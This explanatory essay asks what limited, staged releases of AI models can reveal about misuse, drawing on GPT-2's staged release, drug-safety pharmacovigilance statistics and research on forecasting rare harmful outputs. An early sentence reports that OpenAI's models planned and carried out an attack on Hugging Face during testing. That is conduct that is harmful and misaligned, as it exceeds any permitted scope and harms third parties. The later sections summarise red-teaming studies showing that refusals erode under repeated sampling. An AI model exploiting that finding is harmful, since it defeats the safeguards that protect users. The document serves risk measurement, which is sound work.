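# What a Limited, Staged Release Can and Cannot Show About the Misuse of an AI Model

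## Staged releases, and how drug safety looks for rare harms

In a staged release, a developer gives a new AI model to a limited group first and then widens access in steps. The first group might be a handful of security companies, some government agencies or a few thousand paying customers. After each step, the developer decides whether to let more people in, wait, or take access away again. Developers do this mostly because they worry about misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm. Misuse does not include accidents or harmful acts that a model takes on its own, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models planned and carried out during testing.

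Developers stage releases to protect the public, to give defenders time, and to learn. Restricting access to a dangerous tool limits how many people can misuse it. Defenders gain time when they get the tool before attackers do. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for instance, offers governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access to advanced models so that they can strengthen their systems before new threats arrive. Developers learn by watching how the first users behave. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI would monitor a small group using the hacking-related functions of its GPT-6 Astra model and widen access once it was confident in the model's "calibration". That plan works only if the company can infer something about the next group from the behaviour of the first.

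A developer that wants to protect the public gives early access to the most trustworthy users it can find, but those users are the least likely to reveal what an untrustworthy user would do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, warned that a staged release may not reveal every possible use of a model. It suggested that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, to broaden the range of uses that are discovered.

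Restricted first releases became common in 2026, at least for the models most capable of hacking. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading laboratories as converging on selective access for such models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Later that month, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2026). In October, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google's model went first to selected cyber defenders.

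### GPT-2, the early example

In 2019, OpenAI ran the first widely discussed staged release of a language model, GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs but is tiny by present standards. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI held back the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

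OpenAI mainly increased the size of the model it released at each stage. Anyone could download each version from the day it was released. OpenAI restricted access only to the larger versions, which it shared with partners for study before publishing them. Staged releases today mostly keep one model and widen the group of users, but the reasoning about evidence is much the same. In its May update, OpenAI said staging was meant to give time to assess the models, discuss their implications, and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. In August, it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to publish the full model, but it did not say how much malicious use that would take.

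*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse. The team expected trouble from curious or ideologically motivated people with little skill, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse and a few explicit public plans, but no actual misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and the team attributed the earlier burst to press coverage.

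When the full model came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of all threats. Solaiman and colleagues said more explicitly that their monitoring did not rule out misuse, because actors on the scale of a nation state are harder to observe. They did conclude that low-skilled actors posed a less immediate threat than the company had thought in February. That reading of the evidence seems about right. Forum monitoring finds only people who post on forums, so someone who downloaded the model, wrote phishing emails with it and told nobody would have left no trace that OpenAI could see. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use among the distinctive properties of models that people can download.

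OpenAI based its decision on more than the lack of observed misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the version already public, so the final increase in size seemed to add little credibility. By August the company had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which made withholding it less useful. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda out of it, so misuse was clearly possible regardless of what appeared on the forums.

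Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and, if none existed, would have to generate its own evidence. Medicine has a long record of dealing with the same problem.

### How a medicine reaches the public

Researchers test a new medicine in the laboratory and in animals, then in increasingly large trials in people. They usually start the trials with a few dozen volunteers to find out what dose people tolerate. Next they give the drug to a few hundred patients for early evidence that it works, and then they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often of a thousand or more. A regulator reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the known risks for the patients the drug is meant for. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare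 AI testing with older fields in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, and note that the small early steps are meant to protect people.

An approved drug may still have rare harms that its trials were too small to detect. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include nobody who suffers it. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and they may last only months when patients will take the drug for years. After approval, doctors prescribe the drug for conditions nobody tested it on. Weidinger and colleagues call the side effects of such use nearly impossible to anticipate.

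Regulators therefore keep looking for harms after they approve a drug. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, mostly after they reach the market. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports, which people choose to send when they suspect a medicine has caused harm, without having been systematically asked. For example, a doctor might see an odd rash in a patient on a new drug and write to the regulator. These reports cost little to collect, can come from anywhere the drug is in use, and can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for. But many doctors never send one, and publicity can cause a surge in reports.

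Active surveillance means looking for harms in a defined group instead of waiting for reports. For example, researchers might check the health records of everyone who received a vaccine at certain clinics. This costs more than waiting for reports and covers fewer people, but the researchers know whom they examined, so if they find nothing, they know which group that result applies to.

Either method may produce a signal, which is information suggesting a possible harm that is not yet established but deserves investigation. One example is myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The large vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of people but did not detect it. Weidinger and colleagues credit its discovery in part to VAERS, a US database that collects reports of illness after vaccination. A VAERS report does not prove that the vaccine caused the illness,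 so the reports were only a reason to investigate. The investigation led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

OpenAI's forum monitoring in 2019 falls between these methods. The company looked for misuse instead of waiting for reports, but it monitored only people who chose to post in public, not a defined group of people who had the model. It also had the familiar problem with publicity, since discussion of misuse rose with press coverage and fell afterward.

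The main difference between drug side effects and AI misuse is that people who misuse a model can plan around monitoring. A fraudster who suspects monitoring can wait or disguise the request, whereas a drug reaction does not depend on whether anyone is watching for it.

### Attempts, assistance and harm

Anyone counting cases of misuse must first define a case. It could be at least three different events: an attempt, in which a person asks a model for help with something harmful; assistance, in which the model gives that help; or the resulting harm, such as a person losing money or a hospital losing access to its computers.

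In a hypothetical case, twenty account holders in the first stage of a release ask the model for a fraudulent email. The email should appear to come from a company's supplier and ask the company's accounts department to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The model refuses fourteen of them and writes a usable email for six. Five of those six get no money, because they lose interest or a clerk phones the real supplier. The sixth collects money from two companies.

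| What counts as a case | Accounts with a case | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 20 | The requests in the developer's logs |
| Assistance given | 6 | The model's answers in the same logs |
| Harm in the world | 1 | The two companies, their banks, perhaps the police |

The developer could honestly report any of these numbers. It could also honestly report that it knew of no harm at all, if neither company had noticed the loss before the stage ended, or if both had noticed and had no idea that an AI model wrote the email. (Count victims instead of accounts and the last row becomes two. Count requests, and the first could run into the hundreds.)

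Which event to count depends on the purpose of the count. The public cares about harm, but harm is the rarest of the three events and usually the slowest to surface, and most of the evidence for it is held by people who have no reason to contact an AI company. Counts of assistance are a fair test of the developer's safeguards, though they include help that the fraudster could easily have done without. Attempts are the most numerous and so the most useful in a small release. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a company training its own staff to spot false invoices would send nearly the same request. And if a developer reports refused attempts as "misuse", its record will look worse as it gets better at detecting them.

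These problems are manageable if the developer settles the definition before the release begins. If it waits, it will have to decide whether each ambiguous event counts when it most wants the total to be zero. Current practice seems to fall short of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer without such a list is unlikely to have decided what it will count. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which also makes it hard to specify precisely what to measure.

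The GPT-2 findings look weaker given these distinctions. Talk of misuse on a forum is not even an attempt, and any attempts, along with whatever help the model gave, would have taken place on private computers.

### Exposure

A count of cases also has to be divided by exposure, the amount of use in which misuse could have occurred, to give a rate. Suppose the six fraudsters who got help were among 3,000 accounts. That is two in every thousand, which ought to alarm the developer. Among 300,000 accounts, it would be two in every hundred thousand. Exposure matters for a count of zero too, because finding no cases among 50,000 accounts is much stronger evidence that misuse is rare than finding none among 50.

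Drug regulators know this problem from spontaneous reports, which don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. For the COVID-19 vaccines, health agencies also had records of doses given, by age and sex, so they could calculate rates of reported myocarditis and see that the rates were higher in young males.

For an AI model, the developer can count exposure in accounts, in organisations or in account-months, where one account-month is one account with access for one month. The choice matters when accounts join at different times. If a six-month first stage ends with 3,000 accounts, of which 1,000 had access throughout and 2,000 joined for the last month, the total is 6,000 plus 2,000, or 8,000 account-months. Multiplying 3,000 accounts by six months would give 18,000, more than twice the actual exposure. Organisations are a better unit when one company vets and supervises all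 its own staff, because fifty accounts under one security department are not fifty separate tests.

The definition also includes the condition "could have occurred", which excludes many accounts. An unused account adds no exposure, and an account with the hacking-related functions switched off adds none for hacking, even if its owner wrote poems with the model every day. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between what a developer makes available and what people can actually use, given their money, equipment and skill. A publicly available model may still have very few users if it needs a rack of expensive hardware.

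The exposure to GPT-2 was unknown. Even a complete count of downloads would not have measured it, because one copy might go unused while another served thousands of people. By May 2019, for example, the programmer Adam King had put up a website, TalkToTransformer.com, where visitors could try the published versions without downloading anything. Developers that run a model on their own servers can measure exposure better because they hold the accounts and logs. Alongside the number of cases, they can publish how many accounts had access, for how long and to which functions.

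## Calculating what a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 accounts in the first stage of a release and finds no misuse. It hopes to admit 10 million accounts later and wants to know how many of them might misuse the model. For simplicity, assume that its monitoring detects all misuse by the end of the stage and that later users will behave like the first ones. Real releases don't fully meet these assumptions, usually in ways that make a clean record weaker evidence, so the figures below are close to a best case.

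### The chance of seeing at least one case

The misuse rate, p, is the chance that any one account misuses the model during the stage. If the accounts behave independently, the chance that none of n accounts misuses it is (1 − p)^n. The release's detection power, the probability that a release of that size would reveal at least one case if misuse occurred at rate p, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of cases. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a stage with 10,000 accounts has one expected case, but the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

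| Accounts in the stage | Misuse rate 1 in 1,000 | Misuse rate 1 in 10,000 | Misuse rate 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

If one account in 1,000 misused the model, an invitation-only preview with 200 accounts would still have an 82% chance of showing no misuse. At the same rate of misuse, 10 million accounts would include 10,000 misusers.

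A developer with a clean record has to run this calculation backwards to find the rates that would have made the record surprising. Statisticians usually count a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives an np of about 3. So if no case occurs among n independent users, the 95% upper limit on the rate p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. They recommended using it for groups of more than 30 patients.

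If a developer finds no misuse among 10,000 accounts, the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Widespread misuse is therefore unlikely, but there could still be 3,000 misusing accounts among 10 million. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/n, or 4,600 accounts. If the developer had found one case instead of none, the 95% limit would have been about 4.7/n, only a little over half again as high.

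The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.03% or higher, a stage of this size would produce a clean record at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.03%, because that chance also depends on how likely each possible rate was before the stage began.

### How many patients take a drug before approval

Drug trials also cannot rule out rare harms. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted the people who had taken each of 200 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Successful British applications in the late 1980s had a median of 1,480, so the numbers had barely grown in two decades. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety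 population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the count for 498 medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023 and found medians of 1,787 for standard medicines and 333 for orphan medicines. The yearly median for all medicines combined fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on, partly because more of the new medicines were for rare diseases.

By the rule of three, a harm that none of 1,787 patients suffers could still affect about one patient in 600. With 333 patients, it could affect one in 111. The median for vaccines, which healthy people take, was 9,772, close to the 10,000 accounts in the example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told drug companies in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) to expect some risks to appear only after approval. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on a study of 222 new drugs in which 71, or 32%,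 had a safety event after approval. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

Two studies did not find that drugs with larger trials produce fewer such surprises, although one would expect them to. Cherkaoui, Pinnow and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Variability in Patient Exposure During Premarket Clinical Development*, examined 339 drugs that the FDA approved between 2002 and 2014. Overall, drugs with smaller trials had neither more safety findings after approval nor earlier ones. Among drugs for common diseases, those with larger trials had more safety warnings added to their labels, and those with smaller trials went longer before their first safety finding. Păcurariu, Hoeve and colleagues (2017), in *Is patient exposure preapproval and postapproval a determinant of the timing*, followed new drugs in Europe and also found no link between new safety issues and the number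 of patients who took the drug before approval. However, drugs with more than 1,000 patient-years of use after approval had new safety issues at 2.44 times the rate of drugs with less, although the uncertainty was wide (1.12 to 5.31).

Withdrawals show no pattern either. Duijnhoven and colleagues found that medicines later suspended or withdrawn had, if anything, larger trials than the rest, but only six medicines were in that group. Bouwman and colleagues had 42 withdrawals, but companies gave commercial reasons for 41 of them, so that comparison provides almost no evidence about safety.

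Trial size matters, though comparisons between drugs can hide its effect. Most trials are too small to catch rare harms, so modest differences in size have little effect. Going from 1,000 patients to 3,000 raises the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm from about 10% to only 26%. Size also depends on expected risk, since the FDA recommends more patients when early results look worrying or when the drug is for healthy people. Companies may also run bigger trials for drugs they expect to sell widely, and wide use gives side effects more chances to appear. A developer that went from 10,000 clean accounts to 30,000 would cut its upper limit on misusing accounts from 3,000 to 1,000 among 10 million. This helps, but the developer should still expect to discover the rarest misuse after it widens access.

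### Harms that happen anyway

The rule of three applies only when no cases have been found, but many of the harms people fear from AI are already common. Fraudsters sent fake invoices long before language models existed, and some of a developer's customers would commit fraud whatever tools they had. A developer that counts harm in the world must therefore work out whether there is more of it than usual.

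Suppose one account holder in 1,000 would commit fraud during the stage even without the model, and the developer somehow knows this. Among 9,000 accounts, it should expect 9 fraudsters if the model makes no difference and 18 if the model doubles the rate, though the actual count will vary by chance. If the developer decides beforehand to conclude that fraud has increased at 15 or more cases, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a real doubling about 79% of the time. It therefore needs about 9,000 accounts to reach the conventional 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an increase and allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nobody would commit fraud without the model and one account holder in 1,000 would with it, about 1,600 accounts would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one case.

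The developer will rarely know the background rate so precisely. It may need a comparison group of similar people without the model, and chance affects the count in that group too. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that detecting a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 event with 80% power requires 23,511 people in each group. Their test also allows for a decrease, which raises the number somewhat. For a 1-in-5,000 event, each group needs 117,697 people. Larger effects require far fewer people, and 1,059 per group would be enough to detect a tenfold increase in the 1-in-1,000 event.

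Small increases in risk are hard to detect, as the case of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows. A 2007 analysis that combined many trials estimated that the drug multiplied the risk of a heart attack by about 1.4, from a baseline of 36 in 10,000. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a single trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to detect this increase. The combined analysis led the EU to suspend the drug.

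Some harms can be detected without a comparison group. The FDA's examples are severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. These so rarely occur spontaneously that even one well-documented case, with no other likely cause, is a signal of a possible drug risk. Sudden death is common enough among heart patients that a few cases prove nothing without a control group. With an AI model, one working design for a new kind of weapon would likewise be a signal, while phishing is common enough that a few cases would prove little without a comparison. A developer can avoid much of this problem by counting assistance in its own logs, where it can see that its model wrote a fraudulent email, even if the fraudster might have managed without it.

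A known background rate also makes a clean record suspicious. If one person in 1,000 already commits fraud, 10,000 accounts should include about ten fraudsters, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A developer that finds none should suspect that its monitoring fails to detect them, or that its first users are unusually honest.

### Accounts that are not independent

The number of queries is usually the largest number a developer can quote, but one organisation's queries are very little evidence about how the next will use the model. A bank's security team of 50 people might send a model 300,000 queries in a few months without misusing it. The rule of three, applied to queries, would put the upper limit on the misuse rate at 1 in 100,000. But the queries are good evidence only about that team, because the same 50 people wrote all of them under the same managers, and someone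 who is honest one day will probably be honest the next.

Accounts can have the same problem. Suppose the 10,000 accounts in the example belong to 200 organisations with 50 accounts each. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ, which usually lies between 0 and 1, measures how alike members of the same group are. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, and the 10,000 accounts provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.18%, or nearly 18,000 misusing accounts among 10 million. If everyone in an organisation behaves alike, ρ is 1, the developer has only 200 independent observations, and the limit rises to 1.5%.

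The developer cannot estimate ρ from a stage with no cases, because without any misuse it cannot see whether misusers cluster. It has to use a value from an earlier release or show how the answer changes across plausible values. At a minimum, it can report the number of organisations next to the number of accounts.

Misusers may also come in groups. Suppose that criminals run their accounts in batches of 20 and that, on average, one account in 1,000 belongs to such a batch. A stage with 10,000 accounts would then have ten criminal accounts on average. If these were independent, the developer would have a 99.995% chance of seeing at least one. But ten accounts is only half a batch, so the chance that the stage includes no batch is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and the detection power falls to 39%.

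### Using what the developer already knows

The rule of three uses only the count. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rates before any data arrive, and updates it with the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that the prior is especially important when the count is zero.

Winkler and colleagues use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a medical scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 out of 10,000 patients. A new agent has been used in 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives virtually the same limit. They then tried an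 informative prior, with an average equal to the old agent's rate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. This prior gave an upper limit of 0.11% and an average estimate of 0.022%.

Winkler and colleagues object that a flat prior isn't neutral. It gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have the reaction, which nobody believes. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative can give much lower limits from the same 167 patients. But the 0.11% figure is only as reliable as the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, and a company that wants to sell the new agent has an interest in making that assumption.

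In the running example, suppose the developer's previous model had one confirmed case of misuse among 10,000 accounts. If the developer gives that record full weight as a prior, it has in effect seen one case in 20,000 accounts, and its average estimate is 0.005%. For people who want a simpler way to get a single best guess, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) when there are no cases in n observations. Their paper, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treats the rule of three as a worst case.

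| Method, with no cases among 10,000 accounts | Rate | Misusing accounts among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, upper limit | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| Flat prior, upper limit | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| Flat prior, average | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Informative prior, upper limit | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| Informative prior, average | 0.005% | 500 |
| Quigley and colleagues' estimate | 0.004% | 400 |

Prior knowledge can also raise the estimate. If the previous model had ten cases among 10,000 accounts, the average estimate would be 0.05%, well above the rule-of-three limit. The developer would then have to explain why it had found nothing this time. A sensible practice would be to publish the rule-of-three limit first, followed by any Bayesian estimate and the evidence for its prior, so that outsiders can substitute their own prior.

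An upper limit can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023%. The disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000, so with that false-positive rate, Casey had a 1.8% chance of having it. But the upper limit is deliberately high, so using it understated the danger to Casey. Using an informative prior and the average estimate, Winkler and colleagues put the chance at 5.3%. Similarly, when a misuse detector that has never raised a false alarm flags its first account, a developer who assumes the highest false-alarm rate that the record allows will be too quick to dismiss the warning.

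### When one case is too many

Misuse by up to 3,000 accounts may be tolerable if each one sends some spam. If each one steals $1,000, the total could be up to $3 million. But if the developer fears that somebody will use the model to build a biological weapon, a low rate is not very reassuring, because one success could kill thousands of people. The developer then needs to know whether there will be any case among the 10 million accounts.

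For the chance of even one case to stay below 5%, the rate must be below about 1 in 195 million accounts. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 585 million clean accounts to establish that, nearly sixty times as many as it plans to admit. No first stage can provide that many, so reassurance about the worst kinds of misuse has to come from other evidence, such as whether the model can give useful help with such misuse at all and how reliably it refuses.

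### Forecasting rare answers from small tests

Testers can send a model a much larger number of dangerous requests than a small first stage is likely to produce, but not as many as the model will receive after a wide release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate from a small test how the model will respond to the most dangerous requests in a much larger set.

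The method relies on the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester learns very little about this probability from a single refusal, but can distinguish a query that gets help one time in a thousand from one that gets it one time in a billion by sampling repeatedly or by using the model's internal probabilities for particular words. The tester can therefore learn something even from a test in which the model refused every request.

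Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

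For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10^−6) and the top 0.1% have at least one in ten thousand (10^−4). As the queries became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query among 100,000 would then get the harmful answer about one time in 60, although no query in the test had a probability close to that.

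Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024. A language model wrote the requests, which asked for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In the main tests, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been off by factors in the thousands. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average error was below two percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

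*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also forecasts the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries gets a harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even when no single query reliably gets a harmful answer, because many small probabilities add up. The experiments did not test extrapolations of more than three orders of magnitude. The researchers think their forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure, as real ones do.

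These forecasts predict how the model will respond to queries, not how many people will try to misuse it. In the fraudulent-email example, they predict how often attempts lead to assistance. A developer might forecast the worst answer the model would give across 10,000 requests for help making a chemical weapon, but it would need other evidence to know whether users will send 10,000 such requests or ten. A clean first stage, by contrast, depends on both the users and the model. If the model gave no assistance, the developer can't tell from that alone whether it would have refused such requests or nobody made any.

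Several papers from 2026 extend this work. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that small models that refused nearly all of 313 harmful queries at the first attempt often complied when asked repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries when asked once and to 74% when asked 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and used the estimates to predict risk on untested queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues. OpenAI instead simulates deployment with realistic prompts and measures how often a behaviour occurs. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box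 Language Models* (2026), this approach becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough, much as a small first stage does.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most serious problem for the forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum took real chatbot prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show mathematically that this can happen when the later queries include a rare, dangerous kind that the small test lacks, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries. They propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

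Jones and colleagues hoped that a small beta test could supply representative queries. The first stage of a restricted release resembles a beta test, but if the developer has admitted mainly security companies and government agencies, their queries may well lack the kinds a determined criminal would send.

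## Correcting for misuse that is missed or not reported

The calculations so far assumed that the developer's monitoring finds every case of misuse, but real monitoring misses some. Its detection sensitivity, s, is the share of detectable cases that it finds. (Cases that take months to leave any trace need a separate correction.) Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects, and researchers have often measured s for reporting systems. They usually search a group of patients thoroughly for a side effect and then check how many of the cases anyone had reported.

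### How much drug-safety systems miss

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Doctors did only somewhat better with serious harms, leaving a median of 85% unreported in 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug. The studies used very different methods, so the 94% is a rough guide and shouldn't be applied as a constant in other fields.

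Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them.

Reporting seems to be more complete for vaccines. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, estimated the share of cases captured by VAERS, the US database that received the myocarditis reports. They divided the number of reports per million doses by the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to the health records of several large healthcare organisations. Depending on the vaccine, VAERS captured 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain–Barré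 syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and 13% to 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. An earlier study found that VAERS captured under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

The 64% estimate, for a vaccine against human papillomavirus, is uncertain because the Datalink contained only one case of Guillain–Barré after 2.8 million doses. A second case would have cut the estimate to 32%. The 12% estimate, for a seasonal flu vaccine, is probably too low because Miller and colleagues had to count the doses that manufacturers distributed, some of which were never given. The most useful comparison may be between two groups who received the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. VAERS captured about 55% of cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy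 may explain the difference, although there were only five military reports.

Such differences in reporting can distort a comparison. Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, searched the health records of Valencia, a Spanish region of about five million people, and found 69 cases of the syndrome within 42 days of a COVID-19 vaccination. The regional drug-safety centre had received 19 reports that met the same time limit, or about 27% of that number. Doctors had reported 11 of the 18 cases that followed an adenovirus-based vaccine, such as AstraZeneca's, but 8 of the 51 that followed an mRNA vaccine. The adenovirus vaccines had already been in the news for causing rare blood clots, which probably made doctors more alert.

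The researchers identified cases by diagnostic codes and did not check them individually, so some of the 69 may not have been Guillain–Barré, and the true reporting rate may be higher than 27%. According to the health records, Guillain–Barré was 2.8 times as common after an adenovirus vaccine as after an mRNA vaccine. The ratio calculated from the reports alone would have been about 11. An AI developer that watches one group of customers more closely than another will get the same kind of distortion when it compares their records.

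People also choose which harms to report. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) describe a drug company's telephone calls to 246 patients in Peru who were using its glaucoma drops. The patients mentioned 94 side effects, all mild, and mostly irritated eyes. Over five and a half years and 13 countries, the company had received only 75 spontaneous reports about the same drops, which per dose is less than a ten-thousandth of the rate it got by asking. Of the spontaneous reports, 24% described a moderate or severe reaction. Reactions that were not on the label appeared in 25% of the spontaneous reports, but made up only 3% of the reactions mentioned in the calls. A regulator can tolerate this kind of selection, since it mostly wants to hear about severe and unexpected reactions. It may be a bigger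 problem for AI developers, because the most dangerous users don't necessarily stand out.

### Why people do not report

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, pharmacists and nurses fail to report adverse reactions. They sorted the reasons using an expanded version of a 1976 scheme known as the "seven deadly sins". Ignorance, which includes not knowing how to report and believing that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies. In those studies, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, came up in 85% of the studies. Just under half mentioned complacency, the belief that a drug on the market must be safe, and nearly as many mentioned fear of looking foolish for reporting a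 mere suspicion. A third of the studies mentioned the belief that it is nearly impossible to be sure the drug was to blame.

A clerk who catches a fraudulent invoice has several reasons not to report it to an AI company. She can't tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. She doesn't know that AI companies take reports, she assumes they have already heard about fake invoices, and she has other work to do. A company in a restricted release has a further reason not to report an employee's misuse, since it might lose access to the model. Legal duties to report incidents may reduce this reluctance, but they don't help when nobody has recognised the misuse.

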